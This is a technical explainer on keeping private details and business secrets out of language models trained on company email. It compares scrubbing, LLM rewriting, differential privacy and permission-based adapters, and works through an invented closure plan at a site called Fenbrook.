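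Pseudonyms have a privacy advantage too, because a reader can't easily distinguish a real name the tagger missed from the invented ones around it. Maier and colleagues tested a related effect by giving a language model a passage from a court judgment and ten candidate names for one person in it. The model chose correctly 99.5 per cent of the time on the original text, 34 per cent with labels and 11 per cent with pseudonyms, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They suggest that the model had memorised the published judgments and that the false names disrupted its recall. Anyone who knows the method can remove this advantage by turning the pseudonyms back into labels. The advantage may also matter less for private email, which a general model is less likely to have memorised. On restricted medical letters, the results for both labels and pseudonyms were close to guessing.

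Pseudonyms are hard to keep consistent because software that matches names by spelling treats "Whitlock" and "Dana Whitlock" as two people. In the Enron email, a person's pseudonym changed between messages 37.7 per cent of the time, and an organisation's changed 48.6 per cent of the time. Looser matching would reduce these changes but give more unrelated people the same pseudonym.

How scrubbing affects a model's usefulness depends on the task. Saha and colleagues trained three models to predict from the text of a case whether a court had found a human rights violation. When they scrubbed the test cases, the best model's score stayed at 0.86 with labels and fell to 0.84 with uniform masks, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Names rarely matter for predicting a court's decision, but they are usually needed to write an email. An assistant trained on labels may write "Dear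 PERSON" and need other software to fill in the recipient's name, while one trained on pseudonyms may address customers by a pseudonym from its training data.

### The effect on a trained model

Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on European human rights judgments with and without scrubbing. To scrub the text, they used two taggers together to mask 21 types of detail. They then ran the same tests they had used on the Enron models.

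| Measure | No scrubbing | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23% | 0% |
| Extraction, precision | 30% | 0% |
| Reconstruction of a name | 18% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference, AUC | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Perplexity | 9, or 14 with personal details masked | 16 |

The 1 per cent for inference is what random guessing would achieve. On these measures, scrubbing almost eliminated the leakage of personal details.

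The zeros probably understate the leakage that remained after scrubbing, however, and the experiment can't show by how much, because the researchers used the same taggers to scrub the training text and to find names in the model's output. If the taggers miss the surname Whitlock, it stays in the training text and the model may memorise it. If the model later writes "Whitlock", the taggers will probably miss it again, and the test will record no leak. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite tests on court judgments in which a tagger trained on human-marked examples found 84 to 93 per cent of the personal details, and one without such training found 77 per cent.

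The membership result doesn't have this weakness, since it doesn't rely on taggers. With an AUC of 0.82, someone could still often tell whether a passage had been in the training text, because the model had learned the words around the masks. In the earlier example, a journalist with an alleged memo about the closure could black out the names and still get useful evidence that it was genuine.

Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 9 to 16. That rise overstates the harm, because the unprotected model scored better partly by predicting names and case numbers, which scrubbing is supposed to prevent. When the researchers masked these details for the unprotected model too, its perplexity was 14. The gap between 14 and 16 is a better measure of how much scrubbing harmed the model's predictions of other text.

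### The closure plan without the names

Suppose one message in the Fenbrook thread originally read:

*Anita, Fenbrook will close on 30 June. Please have the £3 million for severance ready, and don't tell Dana Whitlock, who is still on sick leave.*

If a tagger finds every person's name, the message becomes:

*PERSON, Fenbrook will close on 30 June. Please have the £3 million for severance ready, and don't tell PERSON, who is still on sick leave.*

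The scrubbing leaves the plan intact, so a technician who reads it, or gets the same facts from a model trained on it, learns everything that matters. She can also guess who is on sick leave, because everyone at the site knows the manager has been away.

The firm could also set the tagger to remove places and dates, but an assistant trained on the resulting text couldn't schedule a meeting or name the office where it takes place. Maier and colleagues deliberately left dates in their text, but warned that dates can help identify people. Even with places and dates removed, other messages in the thread may mention "the site with 140 staff" or "when the lease on the packing hall runs out". Adding "Fenbrook" to a list of banned words would help only if whoever writes the list already knows about the secret. The password in the thread could also remain, since passwords have no standard format.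 The tagger that Hsu and Berlin built looks for 12 kinds of identifier, but not passwords.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that this problem has no technical fix. Whether a sentence is private depends on who wrote it, who is reading and what the reader already knows, and a tagger has none of this information. They warn that scrubbing thorough enough to guarantee privacy might remove almost all the text. The objection is strongest for secrets that lie in the meaning of a conversation and much weaker for card numbers, which are sensitive in nearly any context and easy to specify in code.

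Models can also memorise the text that remains after scrubbing. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models trained on the Avocado email with names removed could complete real training sequences from the first token alone. The models reproduced some of the sequences. Some of these successes may have been guesses, since grammatical sentences are easier to guess than random words, but removing names didn't stop the models from reproducing sentences that had contained them.

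### Identifying people from context

Someone with direct access to the scrubbed messages, such as the buyer of an archive, can try to identify the people they describe. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulated a person who knows three facts about somebody in a scrubbed dataset. The researchers reworded the facts, used a search program to find the matching record, and had a language model judge how much of the original information the record still revealed.

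After Microsoft's commercial tool scrubbed a set of medical records, 74 per cent of the information in them could still be recovered. The same method recovered about 85 per cent from the unscrubbed records, so the tool made little difference. The figure after scrubbing was also 74 per cent for real conversations between people and a chatbot. However, the medical records were patient descriptions from exam questions, which contain few names for the tool to remove. Much of the recovered information was symptoms and test results, which a medical researcher would want to keep. The percentages therefore measure how much sensitive content remains after scrubbing, and are a poor guide to how many people a stranger could name.

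In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave language models internet access and had them identify users of the discussion site Hacker News and people interviewed by the AI company Anthropic. The models identified them with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much scrubbing helps against this kind of search. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they knew who was behind each one. The strongest models identified the person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. They then selected 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and altered the text in several ways.

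| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average success of 12 model set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.1% |
| Names masked with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Targeted removal of identifying phrases | 2.64% | 35.1% |

After names were masked, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job combined with a project and a time period, revealed who the speakers were. For the last row, the researchers trained a small model on records of earlier searches to mark the phrases that had led to an identification.

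False details reduced correct identifications the most, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details are also a poor choice for a workplace assistant, which would learn them as facts about the company.

These rates would overestimate how often most employees could be identified through the web, because most have published much less about themselves than the people in the study. But a colleague may be able to identify someone without the web. Everyone in a department would know who "the engineer who moved here from the Leeds office in March" is, even though a search engine couldn't identify her.

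### Rewriting messages with a language model

Ordinary phrases can identify people, so a firm might ask a language model to rewrite each message instead of just deleting names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests several ways to do this on 53 real interview transcripts from Anthropic's collection. A model with web search had already linked each transcript to a specific person or small group.

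In their own method, a model with web search first lists the details in a transcript that could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details or reaches a set number of attempts. The software compares the result with the original to find which phrases had to change. It then goes back to the original, generates several replacements for only those phrases, and keeps the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally private, it keeps the more useful one.

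The table shows how many people three models identified, and the share of information about the speakers and their views that another model could still recover from the text.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Name removal with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
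| Earlier method with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Staged rewriting, fixed list of eight traits | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| Staged rewriting, list adapted to each transcript | 0–7 | 69.4–76.1% |

Detailed instructions gave less protection than short ones. The detailed ones specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model seems to have preserved too much. A firm that writes a careful prompt and checks only whether the result reads well could easily make the same mistake.

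Staged rewriting protected people much better than name removal, but it lost about a quarter of the information. It also introduced some errors. Human judges considered 86.9 per cent of the rewritten passages they assessed to be faithful to the original. The method works with open models that a firm can run on its own computers, so the firm doesn't have to send its unscrubbed email to an outside supplier.

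Rewriting gives no mathematical guarantee. Li and colleagues showed that three particular models failed to identify most of the speakers, but a better model or newly published information might make more of them identifiable later. Two of the three researchers also worked on AgentDoxx, so independent tests would be valuable. Generating new messages doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Xin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the medical records and had it write artificial ones, 48 per cent of the original information was still recoverable. Generating the messages under differential privacy would add a formal limit on leakage.

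The method has a more basic problem with business secrets, because Li and colleagues designed it to hide who is speaking while keeping what they say. If the software rewrites the Fenbrook message as "the northern site will shut at the start of summer", the exact wording is hidden but the secret is still readable. To remove the plan, somebody has to tell the model that closures are confidential, which again requires knowing what to look for.

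### Costs and checks

Ordinary scrubbing is still worth doing, mainly because it can be fast. On the Enron email, the fastest well-performing combination of three taggers found 92 per cent of the identifiers and took 0.057 seconds per message, so it could process all 58,636 messages in under an hour. The combination of three with the highest detection rate found 99.7 per cent but took about 26 seconds per message, or 17 days in total. A firm can use the fast combination on everything and save the slow one for mailboxes used for pay or medical absences.

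The firm can also check the tagger before training begins by having reviewers mark the names in a random sample of the original messages and compare their marks with the tagger's. If the tagger has caught all of 300 randomly chosen names, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the tagger misses fewer than 1 per cent of names. No comparable test exists for confidential plans, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the closure may see only a routine message about severance budgets.

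A firm can also combine scrubbing with other safeguards. Lukas and colleagues call scrubbing a crucial part of preparing training data, even for a model trained with differential privacy. On the court judgments, using both reduced the AUC for membership inference from 0.82 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while perplexity stayed at 16.

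## Differential privacy: what it guarantees for email and what it costs

Scrubbing removes only what someone has set the software to find. *Differential privacy* doesn't require anyone to specify what is sensitive, because it limits how much any one part of the training data can change the finished model, whatever that part contains. The limit is mathematical, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But how well it protects a particular secret depends on what the firm counts as one part of its data, which is hard to decide for email.

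### The definition

Two training runs on the same archive can produce different models, because the software picks batches at random and private training also adds random noise. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of these outcomes for two archives, D and D′, that differ in a single *privacy unit*, such as one message or all of one employee's mail. Lukas and colleagues give the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of archives and every set S of possible models,

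Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One unit can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that unit, plus a small allowance δ. Since e is about 2.718, ε = 1 allows a factor of about 2.7 and ε = 8 a factor of about 2,981. A lower ε means stronger protection. δ should be tiny, and Lukas and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of training records.

Suppose a model trained without the Fenbrook plan would, by chance, complete "Fenbrook will close on" with "30 June" in 1 answer out of 10,000. If the whole plan is in one unit, and ignoring δ, training on it can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 10,000 when ε = 1, and to at most 2,981 in 10,000, or nearly 30 per cent, when ε = 8.

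The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, provided they don't go back to the original mail, a property researchers call robustness to *post-processing*. A technician can send thousands of prompts or compare the model's probabilities with the base model's, and the limit still applies. More attempts do raise the chance of a correct guess. A thousand answers would include the right date about 10 per cent of the time even if the model had never been trained on the plan. With ε = 1, training on the plan could raise that to no more than about 26 per cent, and the technician would still have to pick out the right date from the wrong ones.

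### How private training works

The usual method is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It follows ordinary training except in how it combines the gradients. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, set out the algorithm, in which each round has four steps:

1. The software picks a batch of messages at random.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each message.
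3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit C, so that its length becomes exactly C. This step is called *clipping*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for each weight, divides by the batch size and updates the model. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the *noise multiplier*.

The table shows one round for an invented model with only two weights, a batch of four messages and C = 1.

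| Message | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenbrook closing date | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Meeting reminder | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Invoice query | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| Thank-you note | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| Total | (2.7, 3.9) | | (0.3, 0.7) |

Without clipping, the Fenbrook message would account for most of the total, because the model gives the date such a low probability. Clipping cuts the message's contribution to a length of 1. If σ = 1, the noise added to each number in the total also has a standard deviation of 1, so someone who saw the result could not reliably tell whether the Fenbrook message was in the batch.

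The noise also hides what the four messages had in common. In a batch of 4,000 messages with the same mix of gradients, the clipped total would be (300, 700), while the noise would still be about 1. Private training therefore needs large batches, so that a model can learn patterns that occur in thousands of messages while learning very little from any single one.

Each round weakens the privacy guarantee, so the software has to track the total ε. The simplest method adds up the ε of every round, which gives 10 for 1,000 rounds at 0.01 each. More exact methods give a lower total, partly because each message is missing from most of the random batches. In practice, a firm chooses the total ε it will accept, the number of rounds and the batch size, and the software works out how much noise to add.

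### Messages, threads and employees

Most experiments with differentially private language models treat each text record as the unit to protect. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that this protects people unequally. In the version of the Enron email they used, the median sender had 2 records and the most prolific had 5,049. If ε = 1 for each record, the limit for everything a sender wrote is ε = 2 for the median sender and ε = 5,049 for the most prolific, which is too high to give that person any meaningful protection.

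These totals follow from the general rule that a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes kε for a group of k units. If the Fenbrook firm trains with ε = 1 for each employee's mailbox, a secret in eight mailboxes has a group limit of ε = 8, or a factor of about 2,981. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1). Here that factor is about 1,734, so a δ of one in a million becomes 0.17 per cent.

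The next table compares privacy units for the Fenbrook closing date, with ε = 1 per unit. It again assumes that a model trained without the plan would produce the date in 1 in 10,000 answers, and leaves out δ.

| Privacy unit | Units containing the date | ε for the secret | Highest possible chance per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email, eight mailboxes unprocessed | 96 | 96 | No limit |
| One email, identical emails removed | 12 | 12 | No limit |
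| One email, identical emails and quoted text removed | 1 | 1 | 0.027% |
| One employee's mailbox | 8 | 8 | 29.8% |
| One thread, including every copy | 1 | 1 | 0.027% |
| Everything one employee sent or received, including every copy | 1 | 1 | 0.027% |

The factor of 2,981 is an upper limit on how much more likely the model could become to reveal the date after training on eight mailboxes. The actual increase may be smaller, because the limit has to hold for the worst possible data and the best possible questioner. The general rule for groups is also loose, and Chua and colleagues use a tighter calculation designed specifically for DP-SGD.

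Counting only the messages each employee sent would not help much. If all eight people quoted the date in replies to the thread, it would still be in eight units. An employee's unit would also leave out messages that other people write about them. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of Alice writing to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery, which reveals Bob's health but counts only as Alice's data.

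Ganesh and colleagues propose assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients. A firm could then tell employees that the model would be nearly the same even if every email they had sent or received contained completely different text. This works well for the Fenbrook thread because all eight people are on every message. Replacing all of the chief executive's correspondence would replace the whole thread, so the limit is ε = 1 instead of 8.

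The table assumes that the date appears nowhere else, but the head of finance's separate note to an assistant also reveals it. If the unit is a thread, the note counts as a second unit and raises the limit to ε = 2. If the unit is everything a person sent or received, the limit is still 1, because the head of finance took part in both conversations. It would rise to 2 if someone else in the thread then told a colleague in a private message. With this unit, the limit depends on the size of the smallest group of people whose combined correspondence includes every mention of the secret.

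This stronger unit makes it harder to choose the training text. The noise has to hide all of a person's messages at once, so the firm must limit how many messages each person appears in. Ganesh and colleagues tested a method that starts with the messages that have the fewest participants and keeps each one only if none of its participants has reached the limit. They used abstracts of scientific papers, treating the authors as the participants. The method kept about a fifth of the collection with a limit of two abstracts per author, and about a quarter with a limit of three.

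The selection also favoured papers with few authors. This raised the model's error, compared with training on a random selection of the same size, by about as much as cutting ε by a factor of 1.4 or more would. In a company's archive, the same method would keep notes between two people and discard most group discussions, especially those that include a chief executive who is copied into many threads. It would probably leave out the Fenbrook thread. That would protect the plan, but the assistant would also have few examples of how the firm's teams talk to each other.

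### When a secret's audience fits no unit

A secret can spread beyond even a well-chosen privacy unit. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown and colleagues argue that differential privacy makes sense for information with clear borders, such as one person's search history, but that people write messages to share information. More than 300 journalists discussed the leaked financial documents known as the Panama Papers for over a year before publishing anything. Under the group rule, ε for their shared secret would be 300 times larger, meaning weaker protection, even though sharing the secret among 300 people did not make it less sensitive.

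A larger unit of privacy can still leave a secret exposed. Brown and colleagues describe a conversation in which Alice tells Bob about her divorce. If the unit is the whole conversation, the guarantee covers everything the two of them wrote to each other, but not what Bob later writes to Charlie. Ideally, each unit would contain every message that mentions a given secret, but someone would have to find all those messages, and differential privacy is attractive because it avoids that search.

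Lukas and colleagues make a related distinction between who contributed a text and whom it is about. Differential privacy hides the contributor. If several colleagues write to each other that Jane Doe has cancer, it can conceal whether any one of them supplied the information, but the model can still learn that she has cancer. The Fenbrook site manager is in the same position. She isn't on the thread that mentions her sick leave, so a guarantee about her own correspondence doesn't cover it, and she has to rely on the protection given to the people who wrote about her.

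Lukas and colleagues note, however, that people don't usually share sensitive content widely, so protecting the contributors is a reasonable substitute for protecting the person described. The guarantee fully covers a medical detail that appears in only one message to the personnel department. Brown and colleagues also accept that the true leakage is often lower than the provable limit, but they object to telling people that a model preserves their privacy when the guarantee covers only a unit of data. For a firm, this objection is most serious for plans that many people discuss over a long period, as they usually do with reorganisations and mergers.

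Differential privacy also does not account for access rights. It limits what everyone can learn from the model, including the eight people allowed to read the plan, so the assistant would be no better at helping them draft the announcement.

### What still leaked in experiments

Lukas and colleagues repeated their tests for recovering Enron names on models they had trained with ε = 8, using each email as the unit of privacy. This guarantee is fairly weak in theory, but they chose it because it is similar to those used in real products. They cite Apple's QuickType keyboard, which used ε = 8 for each of two daily releases, and Google models with the equivalent of ε = 8.9. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

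| Test on Enron names | Ordinary training | ε = 8 per email |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Extraction, precision | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Reconstruction from the text on both sides | 12.7% | 0.55% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Inference from 500 candidates | 34.1% | 1.9% |

Differential privacy almost eliminated reconstruction and made the inference test far less useful for identifying the person in a message. Inference still succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time with 100 candidates, nearly four times the rate for random guessing, and 1.9 per cent of the time with 500, nearly ten times the rate for guessing. Larger models no longer leaked more in the extraction test, where recall was between 2.1 and 2.3 per cent for all three sizes.

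The private models produced names about a tenth as often as the ordinary models did. Names that occurred only once in the training data never appeared in the private models' output, although some leaked from the ordinary models. The formal guarantee can't explain results this good. If the average name's 12 or so occurrences were all in different emails, its group limit was ε = 96, which rules out nothing. The results support the reply to Brown and colleagues, at least for short details in an email archive.

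Other kinds of detail followed the pattern found in general models. The private Enron model never produced a real phone number, but it did produce real email addresses of about the same length, which are easier to guess. Some of the names it produced may also be guesses, because a model that has learned to write business email will use common first names even if it hasn't memorised anyone.

Inan and colleagues tested stronger protection, covering all of one user's posts together, on the Reddit data they had used to measure leakage through autocomplete. A private model with ε = 3.28 reproduced no strings unique to one user, compared with 3,757 for the ordinary model. It reproduced 11 with ε = 6.20 and 30 with ε = 26.4, even though that last value allows one user's posts to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 290 billion. Protecting users rather than single posts helps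 to explain these low numbers, because protection per post would have weakened each time an automated account repeated a sentence.

Inan and colleagues saved copies of a single private model as it trained. The earliest copy, with ε = 3.28, leaked no strings, but its perplexity was 290.0, compared with 69.4 for the ordinary model, and a model that predicts text so badly will reproduce very little of anything. The copy with ε = 6.20 had a perplexity of 107.8, so the 11 strings it leaked are a fairer indication of what a usable model would leak.

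More recent work has tested facts that occur very often. In one experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, over 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. With ε = 13 or less, it learned none, even though the most frequent facts appeared 900 times in total. By comparison, the highest count for the Fenbrook closing date was 288.

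That result is encouraging for secrets that are quoted many times, but a firm shouldn't treat 900 repetitions as safe. The experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, and Lukas and colleagues recovered names from models trained with differential privacy at ε = 8. Still, the experiment again shows that the group limit can be far higher than the actual leakage.

Google has also trained a general model with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma*. The model has 1 billion weights and a guarantee of ε = 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million samples from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some of its training text.

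This is good evidence about passages, but a passage would be a poor unit of privacy for email. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. The software also splits long documents into several passages and packs short ones together. A quoted thread would therefore be spread over many units, which would weaken its group limit.

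### The cost in quality and computing

Noise and clipping make a model worse at predicting text. The table compares private and ordinary training in four experiments. Perplexities from different collections aren't comparable, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Experiment | Privacy unit | ε | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small on Enron (Chua and colleagues) | All of one sender's emails | 1 | 18.6 | 33.4 |
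| GPT-2 Small on Enron (Chua and colleagues) | All of one sender's emails | 8 | 18.6 | 28.3 |
| Small model trained from scratch on Reddit (Inan and colleagues) | All of one user's posts | 6.20 | 69.4 | 107.8 |
| Larger model fine-tuned on Reddit (Inan and colleagues) | All of one user's posts | 1 | 49.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-2 Large on court judgments (Lukas and colleagues) | One record | 8 | 9 | 14 |

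The Enron results from Chua and colleagues are the closest to a company's situation. They compared two ways of protecting everything a person sent. The first keeps only a few emails from each sender and adds enough noise to hide all of them together. The second picks a batch of senders, averages the gradients from several pieces of each sender's text, and clips that average. The second method did better at every level of ε, but by at most 0.2 points of perplexity. Weakening the guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 8 recovered only about a third of the lost quality.

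A good base model reduces the performance lost to private training, because that training only has to teach it how the firm's text differs. Before Inan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on Reddit posts, its perplexity was 167.9. Private fine-tuning with ε = 1 lowered this to 81.0, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 49.7. On a logarithmic scale, private training achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it does not protect secrets that the base model had already memorised.

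Small firms are at a particular disadvantage. The Enron data that Chua and colleagues used had about 18,000 senders, while the Fenbrook firm has 1,000 employees. If each employee is one unit, a batch can contain at most 1,000 units, however many emails the employees wrote, so the noise is averaged over fewer units. Lukas and colleagues found that 1,268 court cases were too few to train a model with both reasonable privacy and acceptable perplexity. A firm could instead count each email as a unit and have millions of units, but its guarantee for a quoted thread would be much weaker.

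Perplexity can also miss some of the damage. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products and scientific topics that had no article when GPT-J was trained. They then had the model write an article from each title and used another language model to check its statements against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of statements that the real article supported.

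| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Private training removed most or all of the gain in accuracy, yet the private models often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary model. A firm that judged the models by perplexity alone could therefore pick a less accurate model. The differences in the table are only a few percentage points, and one of them, for AI topics with ε = 16, was not statistically significant in every analysis. Human raters found a wider gap among the better AI articles, where they judged that the source supported 54 per cent of the ordinary model's statements and 32 per cent of the private model's.

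Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads the model's probability over more possible words. A model that hasn't learned a fact may supply a false one instead. An assistant trained with differential privacy at the Fenbrook firm might pick up the house style from thousands of emails but invent a supplier's delivery terms, because only a few messages mention them. The training procedure treats rare useful facts and rare secrets alike, so the firm can't have the model learn the facts without also exposing the secrets to the same risk. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably harm the knowledge GPT-J had gained from its general training, however, so the main loss is in new knowledge.

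Performance drops more when a model is trained with differential privacy from the start. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1 and the ordinary model scored 61.0. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma's overall quality as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

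Private training also needs more computation and memory, because the software has to clip each example's gradient separately and use very large batches. An average batch for VaultGemma contained about 518,000 passages. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's specialised AI chips, and each update combined the results of 64 smaller batches. The team also shortened the passages to save computation for the larger batches. Fine-tuning needs much less computation. Chua and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues both trained adapters, which leave far fewer gradients to clip, so the loss of quality is more likely to limit an ordinary firm than the cost of computing.

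### Artificial emails

A firm can also use differential privacy to produce artificial emails and train its assistant on those. It first fine-tunes a model on the real mail with DP-SGD, perhaps teaching it to write a message from a subject line, and then has the model write many new messages. The privacy guarantee also covers these new messages because it still holds after post-processing. If the firm trained the model with ε = 1 per employee, the limit stays at ε = 1 after the model generates 100,000 emails and after the firm uses them to train a second model by ordinary methods.

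Training on artificial emails has practical advantages over using the private model directly. Staff can read the emails before training and remove anything that looks wrong. The firm can give them to an outside supplier without handing over its archive. It can also reuse them when a better base model comes out, with no privacy loss beyond that from training the first model.

However, the guarantee is no stronger than the one for that first model, so a secret in eight mailboxes still has a group limit of ε = 8. An artificial email can also still contain a true secret. For example, it could say that Fenbrook will close on 30 June, either by chance or because enough people's mail mentioned the date. The guarantee limits how much the real mail can raise the probability of such a message, but it doesn't involve checking each message.

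The firm can also undo the protection by going back to the real archive. If it prompts the model with real subject lines, a line such as "Fenbrook closure, 30 June" puts the secret into the artificial data. If it compares the artificial emails with the real ones and keeps the closest matches, it has to count that comparison toward the total ε. To stay within the original guarantee, it could write its own subject lines or have the private model generate them along with the messages.

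Artificial text also carries over errors from the model that produced it. Ramesh and colleagues generated whole articles from titles partly because researchers use the same kind of private training to produce artificial text. Their private models tended to repeat the same false statements across outputs. A second model trained on such text could learn those statements as facts about the firm. Artificial emails are therefore better suited to teaching an assistant the firm's writing style than facts about the firm, which would have to supply current facts in some other way.

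## Keeping access rules: separate models, adapters and retrieval

Differential privacy limits how much the Fenbrook thread can change a model that everyone at the firm uses. A firm can also prevent the internal leak completely by keeping the thread out of every model that the technician can query. This is hard with email because nearly every conversation has a different set of readers.

### The access rule

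Bhatt and colleagues state that a firm may let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Under this rule, only the eight people in the Fenbrook thread, out of 1,000 staff, could use a model trained on it.

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) states this requirement mathematically and calls it *non-interference*. For any prompt from a given user, the probability of each possible answer must be exactly the same whether the firm trained the system on one archive or on another that differs only in what that user may not read.

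For the technician, one archive might contain the closure plan and the other a plan for a summer party instead. If the assistant would by chance give her "30 June" in 1 answer out of 10,000 without the closure plan, non-interference requires the same rate with it, whereas differential privacy would allow a limited rise. Non-interference holds however many copies of the plan the archive contains, and it prevents extraction of a paraphrase as well as the original wording.

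Nobody has to find every message that mentions the closure, either. The head of finance's separate note about severance money has its own recipients, and the same rule applies to it.

The rule doesn't cover what the technician could infer from messages she is allowed to read, or what the base model had already memorised. It also depends on the firm having set its permissions correctly.

### Choosing an audience

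The more people a model serves, the fewer documents it can learn from, because every user must have permission to read every document. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between covering users and covering documents. If an administrator names the intended users, the software selects every document that all of them may read. If the administrator has no preference, the software can look for the audience that gives the most permitted pairs of one person and one document. The table shows invented figures for the Fenbrook firm.

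| Audience | People | Documents all of them may read | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fenbrook site | 140 | 45,000 | 6,300,000 |
| Finance department | 30 | 120,000 | 3,600,000 |
| The eight people in the thread | 8 | 25,000 | 200,000 |

By this measure, the firm should train a model for the Fenbrook site. Checking every possible audience would take far too long in a large organisation, so Bhatt and colleagues' software starts from the existing access lists. For each list, it collects the documents that everyone on it may read, then adds to the list anyone else who may read all of those documents.

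The shortcut works well for shared files because a few groups usually control access to many of them. It works much less well for email. A message between two Fenbrook engineers can't go into a model for all 140 people at the site, even if it only concerns a broken pump. Under the rule, a model for a large audience would train mostly on announcements and mailing-list messages, which are poor examples of how colleagues write to each other.

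### Why separate models multiply

If every employee belonged to exactly one group, the firm could train one model per group and connect each person to the right one at log-in. But many people belong to several groups. Ten groups allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of one or more groups, and 20 groups allow more than a million.

Training a model for every combination would also mean training on the same text many times. Each of the ten groups belongs to 512 of the 1,023 combinations, so the firm would have to train on each group's text 512 times. In practice it would need fewer models, since 1,000 employees can have at most 1,000 different sets of permissions, and most would share theirs with colleagues.

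At the opposite extreme, a firm could train one model per person. The personal models in Google's Smart Compose satisfied the access rule, but they were very simple. Bhatt and colleagues consider a full language model for each employee prohibitively expensive.

Ten groups is also a low estimate for email. Jayaraman and colleagues, in their work on permissioned models, define a group's text as records that require identical credentials. The Fenbrook thread has readers from several departments, so it doesn't belong to any department's text. If the firm files it under finance because the head of finance is on it, the rest of the finance department can query a model trained on the plan. If the firm instead creates a group for every distinct set of recipients, it will have thousands of groups.

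### One adapter per group

Adapters require fewer resources than separate models because all the groups can share one base model. In Jayaraman and colleagues' system, each training batch contains text from a single group and changes only that group's adapter. When an employee logs in, the software around the model looks up the employee's groups and attaches the matching adapters to each request. The employee can't change this selection, so no prompt can switch on a forbidden adapter.

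For people in several groups, they compared three methods:

- Run all the permitted adapters at once and average their effects inside the model.
- Merge the adapters' weights in advance into a single adapter for that combination of groups.
- Train a new adapter on the combined text of those groups.

Running several adapters at once needs no preparation, but performance collapsed with more than two. Merging them worked better for larger numbers, though quality still fell with each adapter added. Training on the combined text worked best, but it again requires separate training for each combination, and the number of combinations multiplies.

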